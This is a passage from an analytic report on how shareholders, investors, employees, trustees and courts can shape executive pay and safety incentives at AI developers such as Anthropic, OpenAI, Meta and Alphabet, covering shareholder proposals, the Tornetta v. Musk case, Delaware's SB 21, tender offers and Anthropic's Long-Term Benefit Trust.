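Shareholders can only vote yes or no in a say-on-pay vote, but they can use a shareholder proposal to ask for something specific, such as a bonus that depends on passing safety tests. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a listed company to print a shareholder's resolution of up to 500 words on its ballot. Under amendments from 2020, the shareholder must have owned at least $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares when it listed in November 2026 would have to wait until November 2027 to file a proposal, which could not realistically reach a ballot before 2028.

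Nearly all shareholder proposals are requests, which a board may decline even if they win a majority. A company may also leave a resubmitted proposal out of its proxy statement if it won less than 5% of the vote at its only recent attempt. The threshold rises to 15% after two attempts and 25% after three. Founders' votes count towards these figures, so a proposal with solid outside support can still fall short.

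#### Meta's 2026 ballot

None of the 20 shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 would have tied pay to the safety of AI models. In the closest one, at Meta's meeting on May 27, a group of investors asked the compensation committee to study whether it could link senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. Proxy Impact, which represents investors on social issues, led the group, and the group also included several orders of Catholic nuns and the Danish pension company PFA. The investors pointed out that Meta calls child protection a top priority but does not explicitly pay anyone for achieving it.

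Meta's board replied that its pay structure already encouraged executives to act on company priorities. The committee that sets bonuses considers four of these priorities, including progress on "societal issues", but does not have to give that one any particular weight.

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 169 million votes for the study and 4,777 million against, or 3.4% support. Excluding Zuckerberg's votes, support would have been about 11%, so the proposal would have failed anyway. The proponents noted that earlier proposals on child safety, which were not about pay, had won 54% of the votes outside management's control in 2023 and 59% in 2024.

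Support for social proposals has fallen since then, which probably explains part of the difference. But the proposal for a study also got less support than other proposals on the same ballot. About 21% of outside votes supported a review of how Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbots, and 33% supported a report on the data it uses for AI. Many outside shareholders who want to know more about Meta's risks apparently don't want to tell the compensation committee how to set pay.

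Another proposal, for an annual say-on-pay vote, had far more support from shareholders other than Zuckerberg. It failed with 27.1% of the vote, but excluding his votes it won about 87%, and Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) also found that most other shareholders supported it. Meta's board responded that shareholders had approved a vote every three years as recently as 2025. Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes, so that approval was weak evidence of what other shareholders wanted. Meta's next say-on-pay vote will be in 2028.

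The Illinois state treasurer and a Schroders fund proposed that Meta publish its voting results by share class, which would make these estimates unnecessary. That proposal also failed, with 20.1% of the vote. The blog puts its support among outside shareholders at 65%, while Glass Lewis describes it as just short of a majority. They can't both be right, and settling the question would require the figures Meta declined to publish.

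The table compares official results with the estimates for both companies. The Alphabet estimates leave out all Class B votes and count abstentions, while the Meta estimates leave out only Zuckerberg's votes and ignore abstentions.

| Company | Subject of the vote | Support as counted | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of AI data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
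| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight as a formal duty of the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta | Say-on-pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Meta | One vote for every share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of AI data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta | Study of tying pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Outside shareholders overwhelmingly want more power over both companies, but even with that power they would not have passed any of the proposals about AI or child safety.

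#### Falling support and a missing referee

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The founders' votes lower the average every year, so they can't explain the fall. But the mix of proposals changes each year, and one or two unpopular proposals can sharply lower an average over a few ballots. In 2026, a proposal at Amazon for an AI advisory council that included workers won 0.001%. The most popular AI proposal at the three companies that year, also at Amazon, won 18.4% and was about whether AI data centres would stop the company from meeting its climate targets.

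Glass Lewis thinks investors will not overrule a board on AI unless the proponent identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. Alphabet's audit committee may also have seemed too busy for more work. If Glass Lewis is right, a proposal for safety-linked pay would do better by naming a failure that the existing pay plan rewarded than by asking for responsible AI in general terms.

Companies can also now keep proposals off the ballot more easily. Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a proposal on certain grounds, for example because it deals with ordinary business. Companies used to ask SEC staff to agree before excluding one. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop reviewing most of these requests for the season, which left the decision largely to the companies.

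Amazon's ballot shows the effect. In 2025 the company tried to exclude 12 proposals. SEC staff agreed in five cases, the proponents withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached the ballot. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice and Meta none, but a vote poses little threat to either company.

A shareholder who thinks a company has wrongly excluded a proposal can still sue in federal court, but that costs far more than submitting the proposal. Proposals on senior executives' pay should be harder to exclude than most, because SEC staff have traditionally treated them as a proper subject for shareholders rather than as ordinary business. This tradition helps less when the staff are not reviewing exclusions.

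SpaceX could set an even higher threshold for shareholder proposals. It is a Texas company, and a 2025 Texas law lets many listed companies require shareholders to hold at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes to submit one. It is unclear how far such a limit would apply if it conflicted with the federal rule.

### Lawsuits

A court can cancel a pay award, which an advisory vote cannot do. Shareholders usually sue over pay on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), so any money they win goes to the company. Someone with only a few shares can bring such a suit in Delaware, where Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic are incorporated.

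Winning a lawsuit over pay is hard because judges normally defer to directors who were informed and had no personal interest in the decision. Disney's shareholders sued over a severance package of about $130 million for Michael Ovitz, who had been president for 14 months, and in 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court sided with the directors. Judges look much more closely when a controlling shareholder is on the other side of the deal. The defendants may then have to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

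#### Musk's pay at Tesla

The most important recent case is *Tornetta v. Musk*. In 2018 Tesla's board gave Musk options in 12 instalments, each covering 1% of the company's shares. For Musk to receive each instalment, Tesla had to reach a market-value target, ranging from $100 billion to $650 billion, and a target for revenue or profit. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother approved the plan with 73% of the votes cast. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued that June. By January 2023 Tesla had met the targets for all 12 instalments.

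A year later Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads Delaware's Court of Chancery, cancelled the whole award, then worth about $56 billion. Musk had only 21.9% of the votes, but she found that he had controlled this decision through his position and his ties to the directors. He set the pace of the process, and she saw no evidence that the board had bargained with him over the size of the award. She also found that Tesla had not told shareholders enough about the directors' conflicts of interest before they voted.

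Tesla then asked its shareholders to approve the same plan again and sent them a copy of her ruling. ISS and Glass Lewis both advised them to vote against it, but a majority of the shares not connected to Musk voted for it in June 2024. McCormick ruled that a vote held after the trial could not undo the judgment. By then, Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas.

The Delaware Supreme Court issued the final ruling on December 19, 2025, in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025). It restored the award and gave Tornetta, the plaintiff, $1 in damages. The justices reasoned that cancelling a deal is meant to put everyone back where they started, and nobody could give Musk back six years of work. They did not count the rise in the value of his existing shares as payment for that work. They also held that Tornetta, not the directors, had to propose a smaller remedy, and he had dropped his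 earlier request to bring the plan into line with what other chief executives earned.

The justices disagreed about whether the directors had done anything wrong, so they did not decide the question. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*, Bell, Kristy and Grasso list the issues this left open, including whether someone with 21.9% of the votes can be a controlling shareholder.

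A shareholder who wants to challenge an AI executive's award would do better to sue soon after the grant and ask for a reduction as well as cancellation. The case over Musk's Tesla award took seven and a half years, and he had earned all of it in less than five. Even a complete victory would not have given Tesla's executives better incentives, because a judge who cancels an award does not design its replacement, and the dispute was only about whether Musk got too much and whether shareholders knew enough.

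#### Delaware's 2025 law

While the appeal was pending, Delaware changed the rules for later cases. SB 21, a law passed in March 2025, defines a controlling shareholder for the first time, as Hogan Lovells' *SB 21 Survives* (2026) explains. Such a shareholder must have a majority of the votes or the right to elect most of the board, or else at least a third of the votes and equivalent power over the company. Musk's 21.9% at Tesla would not have met this definition.

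The law also gives controllers a safe harbour for deals with the company, other than those that take it private, if either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of disinterested shareholders properly approves the deal. Delaware's courts previously required both approvals before they would defer to the board. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) notes that the safe harbour protects controllers against damages and against orders such as cancellation of the deal.

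The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law on February 27, 2026, including its application to earlier deals, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections* describes the law as effectively undoing protections for minority shareholders that judges had built up over many years.

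A founder can now get a large award past the courts with a careful committee and no shareholder vote. This matters most where the person who controls the company also receives the pay. Zuckerberg, Page and Brin take no share awards, so the courts would probably defer to the board anyway when Meta or Alphabet pays its other executives. Anthropic's founders do receive awards, and the company will presumably want a committee of outside directors to approve them.

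Musk's awards at SpaceX fall under Texas law, which makes it harder for shareholders to sue. Since 2025 a listed Texas company has been able to bar derivative suits by anyone with less than 3% of its shares. At SpaceX's June share price, a 3% stake would cost more than $25 billion. Tornetta, who held nine shares, could not have brought a derivative suit under such a rule.

#### What settlements can achieve

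Shareholders have won more by settling lawsuits than by taking them to judgment. Tesla's directors agreed in 2023 to return about $735 million of their own pay to the company. In November 2025 Meta's directors settled a suit over their oversight of users' privacy for $190 million.

Alphabet's settlement may be the most useful precedent. Two Michigan pension funds had accused its leaders of exposing the company to antitrust penalties. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on legal compliance and to set up a separate board committee for risk. It created the committee that October, and the next spring its board cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. A judge probably could not have ordered all that, but the two sides can agree to almost anything in a settlement. After an AI accident that cost a company a lot of money, shareholders could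 sue and seek changes to executives' pay in a settlement.

Shareholders would still be suing over harm to the company. Someone who was injured by a model but owns no shares could not bring the case, and an accident that hurt the public but cost the developer nothing would not give shareholders much of a claim.

Anthropic is a partial exception because it is a public benefit corporation. Shareholders who together own 2% of a listed Delaware public benefit corporation, or $2 million of its shares if that is less, can sue to make the directors balance profit against the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. This duty is much broader than most directors have, but a board meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. Most pay plans would meet that standard.

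### The defence of founder control

Alphabet argues that its share structure protects the company from short-term pressure and lets managers make large, long-term bets, such as its early work on AI. Meta argues similarly and adds that various studies have found that unequal voting rights do not hurt a company's performance.

Founder control could benefit safety. In the earlier example of the rushed release, an ordinary shareholder preferred to rush. A founder with a secure majority of votes could choose the careful release, accept a fall in the share price and keep the job, whereas a chief executive who depends on outside votes might not.

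But the same security protects a founder who wants to rush, and investors don't always push for speed. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, which proposed equal voting at both companies, pointed out that Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 after investors became worried about its AI spending. Their worry was about money rather than danger, but Meta might have built less if they had been able to vote on the spending.

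Lucian Bebchuk argued that even bank executives who think like long-term shareholders ignore losses that fall on other people. Studies of company performance can't show whether long-term pay reduces those losses because they measure what shareholders earn.

The defence of founders' extra votes is weakest when those votes last for life. Page and Brin have stepped back from running Alphabet but still control 52.7% of its votes. NorthStar proposed phasing out the extra votes over seven years, a period that the Council of Institutional Investors, a group of large US investors, also recommends. That would let a founder protect an unusual company while it is young and give outsiders a say later.

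The 2026 ballots suggest that equal votes would give outside shareholders real influence over how much executives earn and how often they have to defend their pay. Adopting safety conditions would also require those shareholders to change their minds, since only about one in nine of their votes at Meta supported even a study of the idea. Zuckerberg at Meta, and Page and Brin at Alphabet, could back a safety condition without having to persuade any outside investors.

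## What can investors and employees do at a privately held developer?

A private company does not have to hold a say-on-pay vote or put a shareholder's resolution on a ballot. Investors can still write conditions into a contract before they invest, and they can withhold their next payment. Employees can resign. These are the main options at OpenAI, as they were at Anthropic until it went public.

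### What an investor can ask for

Private companies raise money in financing rounds by selling investors preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and staff do not. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body for US investors in young firms, publishes free model contracts that set out the usual rights. Bartlett (2023), in *Standardization and Innovation in Venture Capital Contracting*, examined nearly 5,000 company charters and found that use of the NVCA's model rose from less than 3% in 2004 to nearly 85% in 2022. His sample covers companies' early rounds. A developer raising tens of billions of dollars will have negotiated every line, so the models are a guide to what investors normally ask for but don't establish which rights OpenAI's investors have.

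Investors usually want seats on the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that investors who control a start-up's board can influence which senior managers it hires and fires, what it pays them and how many stock options it grants. OpenAI's investors can't control its board, because the OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors.

Investors also negotiate protective provisions, which let them veto particular actions. Under an optional clause in NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, last updated in September 2023, a company needs the board's approval to create a share plan for staff or add shares to an existing one. The parties can require that this approval include the directors elected by investors.

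NVCA (2024) went further in a companion contract between a company and its investors. One optional clause barred the company from hiring or dismissing an executive officer, or changing that officer's pay, explicitly including option grants and share awards, unless the investors' directors agreed. This is the closest thing a private company has to a binding say-on-pay vote, and it applies before the executive is paid. Another clause set the standard four-year vesting schedule for staff and stopped the company from speeding it up without the board's approval.

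The next edition, NVCA (2025), omits both clauses, although the notes to the model charter suggest that lawyers consider putting such vetoes in the charter instead. The 2025 contract still has an optional rule that the board must approve severance of more than $200,000 for any one person.

A pay condition could be stronger in a company's charter than in an ordinary contract. The model charter includes optional wording that makes any act in breach of it void, whereas a company that breaks a contract may only have to pay damages. An investor who cared more about public safety than about returns would also want the veto to belong to shareholders, because a director elected by investors must act for the company and all its shareholders, while investors may generally vote their own shares as they choose.

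A veto can only block a pay plan, so an investor who wanted executives' shares held back for five years would have to refuse other requests until the board agreed. The most frequent chance to do this is when the developer needs to enlarge its staff share plan, since a fast-growing developer keeps running out of shares to give new employees. But refusing would anger engineers before it put pressure on the chief executive.

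Information rights would help an investor decide what to ask for. The 2025 contract entitles larger investors to regular accounts, the annual budget and a count of the shares and options the company has issued or reserved. They can use these to estimate how much of the company is going to staff, but they can't tell what the board promised the chief executive or on what conditions. An investor with the right to send an observer to board meetings would also see the directors' papers. Investors must keep what they learn confidential, so they can't alert the public.

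### When investors have most power

An investor has the most bargaining power before signing and much less once the company has the money. Paying in stages can preserve some of that power. NVCA (2025) announced in October that its documents now cover rounds in which investors release money over time or when the company reaches a milestone. A milestone could be the board adopting a new executive pay plan.

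An investor's influence depends just as much on whether the company can raise money elsewhere. Fan and Nguyen describe what can happen when a start-up has to raise money at a lower valuation than before. New investors may insist that earlier ones give up their preferred shares, accept a smaller stake or let the new investors appoint a new board. These investors could easily add a condition about pay. The leading AI developers, however, have mostly had more willing investors than they needed.

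OpenAI's planned listing also sets a deadline. In the NVCA's model contract, information rights and most of the company's promises to investors end immediately before the shares start trading. An investor who wanted a lasting change at OpenAI would need to get it into something that survives the listing, such as the executives' award agreements.

#### SoftBank's conditional investment in OpenAI

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, used staged payments to push OpenAI to change its corporate structure in 2025. That March it committed up to $40 billion, part of which it planned to have other investors provide. OpenAI's business was then a capped-profit company under a nonprofit, and its managers were trying to convert it into one with ordinary shares. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank could cut its own contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish the conversion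 by the end of the year. SoftBank (2025) told its shareholders that the second payment, including the other investors' share, would fall from up to $30 billion to $10 billion if certain conditions were not met.

OpenAI reorganised in October. On December 26, SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment, raising its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

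A pay condition could work in much the same way. The investor would hold back part of the money until the board adopted a plan that, for example, delayed a third of each executive's shares for five years. Checking whether the board had done this by the deadline would be far easier than agreeing on whether the company's models had become safer.

The case is weaker evidence that an investor could impose terms that managers disliked. OpenAI's leaders already wanted to restructure, so the deadline probably sped up something they would have done anyway. The March deal also allowed OpenAI to look for other investors to replace any money that SoftBank withheld, and by December others had contributed $11 billion in an oversubscribed offer. An investor who insisted on unpopular pay terms might have been replaced by one who didn't.

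### Investors that also sell computing power

Some of the biggest investors in private AI developers have been cloud companies, which rent out the computers that developers need. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, lists the investments reported by January 2025. Microsoft had put about $13.75 billion into OpenAI. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Google had put in $2.55 billion.

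These sums bought little formal power over pay. Press reports cited in the study indicated that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Their shares remained non-voting when Anthropic listed. Lichtenberg explains that these Class N shares carry votes only where the law requires it, and become ordinary voting shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

Scrutiny from competition regulators is one reason for big technology firms not to seek more control over the AI developers they invest in. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership. An investor that competes with a developer would attract the same scrutiny if it tried to set the developer's executive pay.

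Cloud companies do have softer forms of influence. The FTC's staff found that at least one partnership let the investor's leaders consult with the developer, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. At least one contract effectively barred the developer from launching a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud service. A contract can therefore limit when a developer releases a model, though this limit was meant to protect the cloud company's sales.

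Computing power is probably cloud investors' strongest lever, because a developer can't train a new model without it. A cloud company could in theory make its next supply contract depend on executives' pay, but it earns more when a developer trains bigger models and attracts more users. Amazon and Google also got part of their investment in Anthropic back as business, since Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. One cloud company noted in an internal document that its risk was limited, because it could resell the computers or use them itself if the developer ran out of money.

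### Would investors use this power for safety?

Most investors in a developer are in the same position as the shareholder in the release example, who preferred to rush. An investor who bargained over executives' pay purely for financial reasons would probably try to bring the executives' incentives closer to that shareholder's.

Some investors have reasons to be more careful. A cloud company with a much bigger business of its own would, like an index fund, lose money elsewhere if a model caused widespread damage. Others invest partly because they worry about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in the AI developer DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large financing round in 2021, hoping to make the field safer. In a 2023 interview with the news site Semafor, he said this approach had failed.

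A donor has come closer to gaining a say over a chief executive through funding. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to influence its work on safety. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year. She later voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI could offer a donor a seat because it was then entirely a nonprofit and had no shareholders, so an investor in an ordinary company would find this hard to copy.

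No investor in a private AI developer is publicly known to have asked for a safety condition in executives' pay, though the contracts are confidential, so one may have tried. Investors' reaction to Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI gives some idea of their priorities. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic's investors and clients, worried that a board might remove a successful chief executive, spent the weekend of the dismissal asking Anthropic's general counsel whether the same thing could happen there. He assured them that it couldn't.

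### Staff shares and the return of Sam Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, the company's staff were soon to have a chance to sell some of their shares. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy shares from a private company's staff and early backers. The offer valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. It was in its final stages and could have closed the following month, but the dismissal put it in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023).

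By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing the board to take Altman back. On Monday Microsoft announced that he and Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, would lead a new research lab there. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter that day threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The signers wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone.

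OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return late on Tuesday. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, then reported that the share sale was back on track. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares, and possibly more. If employees had sold $1 billion of shares, the average for each of the 700 would have been about $1.4 million.

The employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but it's hard to tell how much it mattered. Their letter was about the board's competence and the company's mission. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a board that distrusted Altman but failed to persuade executives and staff that he should go. Employees might well have rebelled against an unexplained dismissal even with no money at stake. Microsoft also offered to match their pay, which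 would have made leaving less costly. About 96% of the staff signed, so it would be hard to test the financial explanation by checking whether people with more shares to sell were more likely to sign.

The share sale gave the investors leverage that did not depend on votes. Microsoft had no seat on the board and Thrive could not overrule the directors, but Thrive could decline to buy the staff's shares and Microsoft could hire the staff. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it could carry on the work alone if OpenAI disappeared. Outsiders who want a board to be able to dismiss a chief executive over safety should therefore also look at how staff are paid. A board could reduce this pressure by getting buyers to promise that a share sale will go ahead whoever runs the company.

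### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff pressure can also change pay terms directly, as it did with the OpenAI exit documents that threatened departing employees' vested equity. Employees had 60 days to sign, and the terms barred them from criticising the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. Company documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from tender offers, which could be almost as damaging as cancelling their equity, because shares in a private company are worth little to someone who may never be able to sell them.

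Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. Vox reported on the agreements in mid-May, the same week that the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had come second to products.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers and had his signature on them. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. In June CNBC reported that the company would let current and former staff sell on equal terms in future tender offers.

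OpenAI gave way within about a week of the first report. The clause was hard to defend in public, dropping it cost the company almost no money, and keeping it would have deterred researchers it was trying to hire. The critics also had the documents, because departing employees had received them. A campaign over executives' pay would lack most of these advantages. Staff don't normally see their executives' award agreements, and Rule 701 doesn't require the company to disclose them. Altman's deputies would also lose something if they had to wait five years for their shares. Employees could still threaten to leave, but they might not want to do so to win a rule that could later apply to them.

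### Tender offers and buybacks

Shares in a private company work roughly like deferred pay, because executives usually can't sell even vested shares until the company goes public or someone buys it. Tender offers and buybacks, in which the company itself buys the shares, shorten the wait.

*OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported in August on a planned sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. The buyers included Thrive and SoftBank, which was still waiting for OpenAI to restructure. Parameter reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares that October, an average of roughly $11 million each. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 people sold the maximum and received about a third of the money.

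Anthropic's buyback earlier that year was smaller, with a limit of $2 million a person. The Decoder reported that current and former staff with at least two years' service could each sell up to 20% of their shares. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. Its value at the listing was about 28 times as high, but each old share gained less than that because the company issued new shares in between.

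Early share sales can make rushing more attractive to an executive. The invented firm from earlier could be worth 110 after careful testing or 150 after a rushed release. Suppose a disaster would take two years to surface, and an executive who owns all the shares can sell some at the higher price before then. If she sells a fifth, she keeps 30 whatever happens and risks only the other 120. The table gives the chance of disaster below which she would do better by rushing.

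| Part of her holding sold before a disaster could surface | Rushing pays if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| One-fifth | 33% |
| Half | 53% |
| Three-quarters | any level |

This assumes the buyers don't know about the danger. If they knew the odds and paid accordingly, selling early would make no difference to her choice. Buyers in a tender offer receive some information from the company, but the sellers may know much more about how well they tested a model.

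A $30 million limit on share sales matters little to someone with a stake as large as Brockman's, but much more to managers one or two levels down. A senior manager with $40 million of vested shares could have sold three-quarters of them in OpenAI's October sale (the last row of the table). Such managers may well decide how long a test runs or what goes into the report that the chief executive reads before a release.

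Investors may have more say over these sales than over salaries. The NVCA's model charter requires their consent to most share buybacks, except when a company buys back shares from someone who leaves for no more than the original price. The parties can also let the board approve other buybacks. The NVCA's 2024 contract required a company, until it listed, to keep the right to buy any shares an employee wanted to sell, unless the board waived this requirement. Buyers in a tender offer are in an even stronger position because they supply the cash. They could ask for a lower cap on sales by anyone who decides on releases, or hold back part of the price for several years.

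There is a good argument for letting ordinary employees sell their shares. Kokotajlo had to weigh most of his family's wealth against his freedom to criticise OpenAI. A researcher who has already sold enough shares to buy a house can more easily refuse to approve a test or resign in protest, and loses less if a public warning makes the share price fall.

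## Can trusts, foundations and attorneys general control incentives?

Investors and employees who put pressure on a developer usually own part of it, so they gain when its share price rises. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given power to people who are supposed to put the public first. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, and its trustees may not own shares. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints all of OpenAI's directors, although it owns a large stake in the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, supervise the Foundation and have no stake in OpenAI. None of them sets executives' pay directly, but the trust and the Foundation choose directors who do.

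### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors decide how much weight to give shareholders, the people the company affects, and the public purpose in its charter.

This gives a board more freedom over pay. Suppose the directors made executives wait ten years for their shares and several good executives left. If shareholders complained that the plan sacrificed profit, the directors could reply that the law required them to consider the public. But they could also defend a plan made up entirely of stock options, by recording that they had considered the public's interests and decided that fast growth would serve the public. Both plans would probably pass a court's lenient test.

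Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and the stake they need depends on whether the company is listed. At Anthropic, the $2 million minimum for listed companies came to about 24,000 shares at the listing price. Shareholders of a private company need 2% of its shares, which would be worth $10 billion at the $500 billion valuation of OpenAI's October 2025 share sale. OpenAI's directors will therefore become much easier to sue once the company lists. Shareholders who win probably won't get damages. Most companies protect their directors from paying damages except in cases such as disloyalty or bad faith, and Delaware law doesn't count a failure to balance as either unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

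Delaware's courts have had few chances to interpret these rules, and none involving a company as large as Anthropic. According to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, Anthropic expected to be worth about 30 times as much as the next most valuable listed public benefit corporation, the software maker Veeva Systems.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design it as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts manage money for named people, but this one serves the same purpose as the company, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees hold a special Class T share that lets them elect and remove certain directors. At first they could choose one of five directors. They gained more seats as time passed and the company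 raised money, and they now choose four of seven. In 2025 they picked Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings (Los Angeles Times, *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic*, 2025).

Financial Express reports that Anthropic pays each trustee $400,000 a year in cash and gives the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, another $25,000. The trust's rules forbid pay that depends on Anthropic's profits or on anything the company does. A trustee is therefore roughly like the person in the release example who was owed a fixed 50, and gains nothing when a rushed release succeeds. Trustees do have a reason to keep the job, though. They serve one-year terms, and their fellow trustees decide whether to reappoint them.

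The trustees also have the means to investigate pay. Anthropic gave the trust itself $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, more than five times what the trustees earned in that period, so the trustees could probably hire their own pay consultants. They may ask the company for any information reasonably relevant to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense, but neither reason would cover an executive's award agreement. The trustees could have studied award terms before the public first saw them in October 2026.

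### The founders' share

The first confidential draft of Anthropic's listing papers gave the founders no special vote, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft gave them a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the general vote, including in the election of the three directors whom the trustees don't choose. The company's reason, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

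A proposal that the founders opposed would fail with 49.9% of the vote even if every other shareholder supported it. If the founders are deadlocked, their votes are counted in the same proportions as everyone else's, so they have no effect on the result. All seven founders could tie only if someone abstained, but a tie becomes easier once a founder leaves. If six remained and split three against three over a shareholder proposal to hold back executives' pay, and 60% of the other votes supported it, the proposal would pass with 60%. If one of the three founders supporting it changed sides, it would fail with about 30%.

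The share has no expiry date, but KSL reports that it will disappear once most of the founders are no longer involved, and that Anthropic will then divide its board into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms. Public shareholders would then have meaningful votes, but on only a few directors at a time, and the trustees would still elect the majority of the board. Most large US companies now elect every director annually, which tends to make boards more responsive on matters such as pay.

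### Could the trustees change a pay plan?

The board's compensation committee is responsible for executives' pay at Anthropic. All its members are independent directors, according to Financial Express, and its chair is Vas Narasimhan, who also runs the drug company Novartis. Dario and Daniela Amodei sit on the board but cannot join the committee because they are executives. They presumably fill two of the three seats that the founders' share controls. If so, the trustees chose at least four of the five outside directors, and therefore most members of any compensation committee of three or more.

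The trustees have therefore already shaped pay by choosing directors, whether or not they had pay in mind. If they wanted a safety condition in the next round of awards, the simplest method would be to raise it with the directors they had elected. They can't give those directors orders, since each must use her own judgement, and they can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. But they could replace a director who refused with one who agreed, and a majority of the new board could then change the membership of the compensation committee.

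The founders have some protection against a board majority chosen by the trustees. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's structure, told DT Next that a committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the trustees' four appointments. If the founders blocked that appointment, the trustees could count on only three of the seven seats, one short of a majority. Fried thought the changes before the listing had "watered down" the trust's power without fundamentally altering how the company is governed. Daniela Amodei also sits on the nominating committee, which Anthropic can allow because it is a controlled company.

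Even a sympathetic board would have come too late to change current executives' incentives much. Directors can attach conditions to new awards, but they generally can't rewrite an old one against an executive's wishes, and the founders' existing shares are worth far more than their recent awards. The 2024 options held by Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, would be worth more than $1 billion at the listing price, about five times as much as everything the board gave him in 2026. The trustees could have much more influence over the pay of executives who join later.

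### Who can overrule the trustees?

Anthropic's shareholders can change the terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects shareholders, and add that the required majority grows over time. Before Anthropic published the details, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

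Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the same provision a "kill switch". They expect it to make the trustees more cautious, because shareholders could remove both the trust and the directors it had elected. They wrote before the founders' share became public. Mowshowitz, who read the final terms, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Staff other than the founders will receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters, presumably including changes to the trust.

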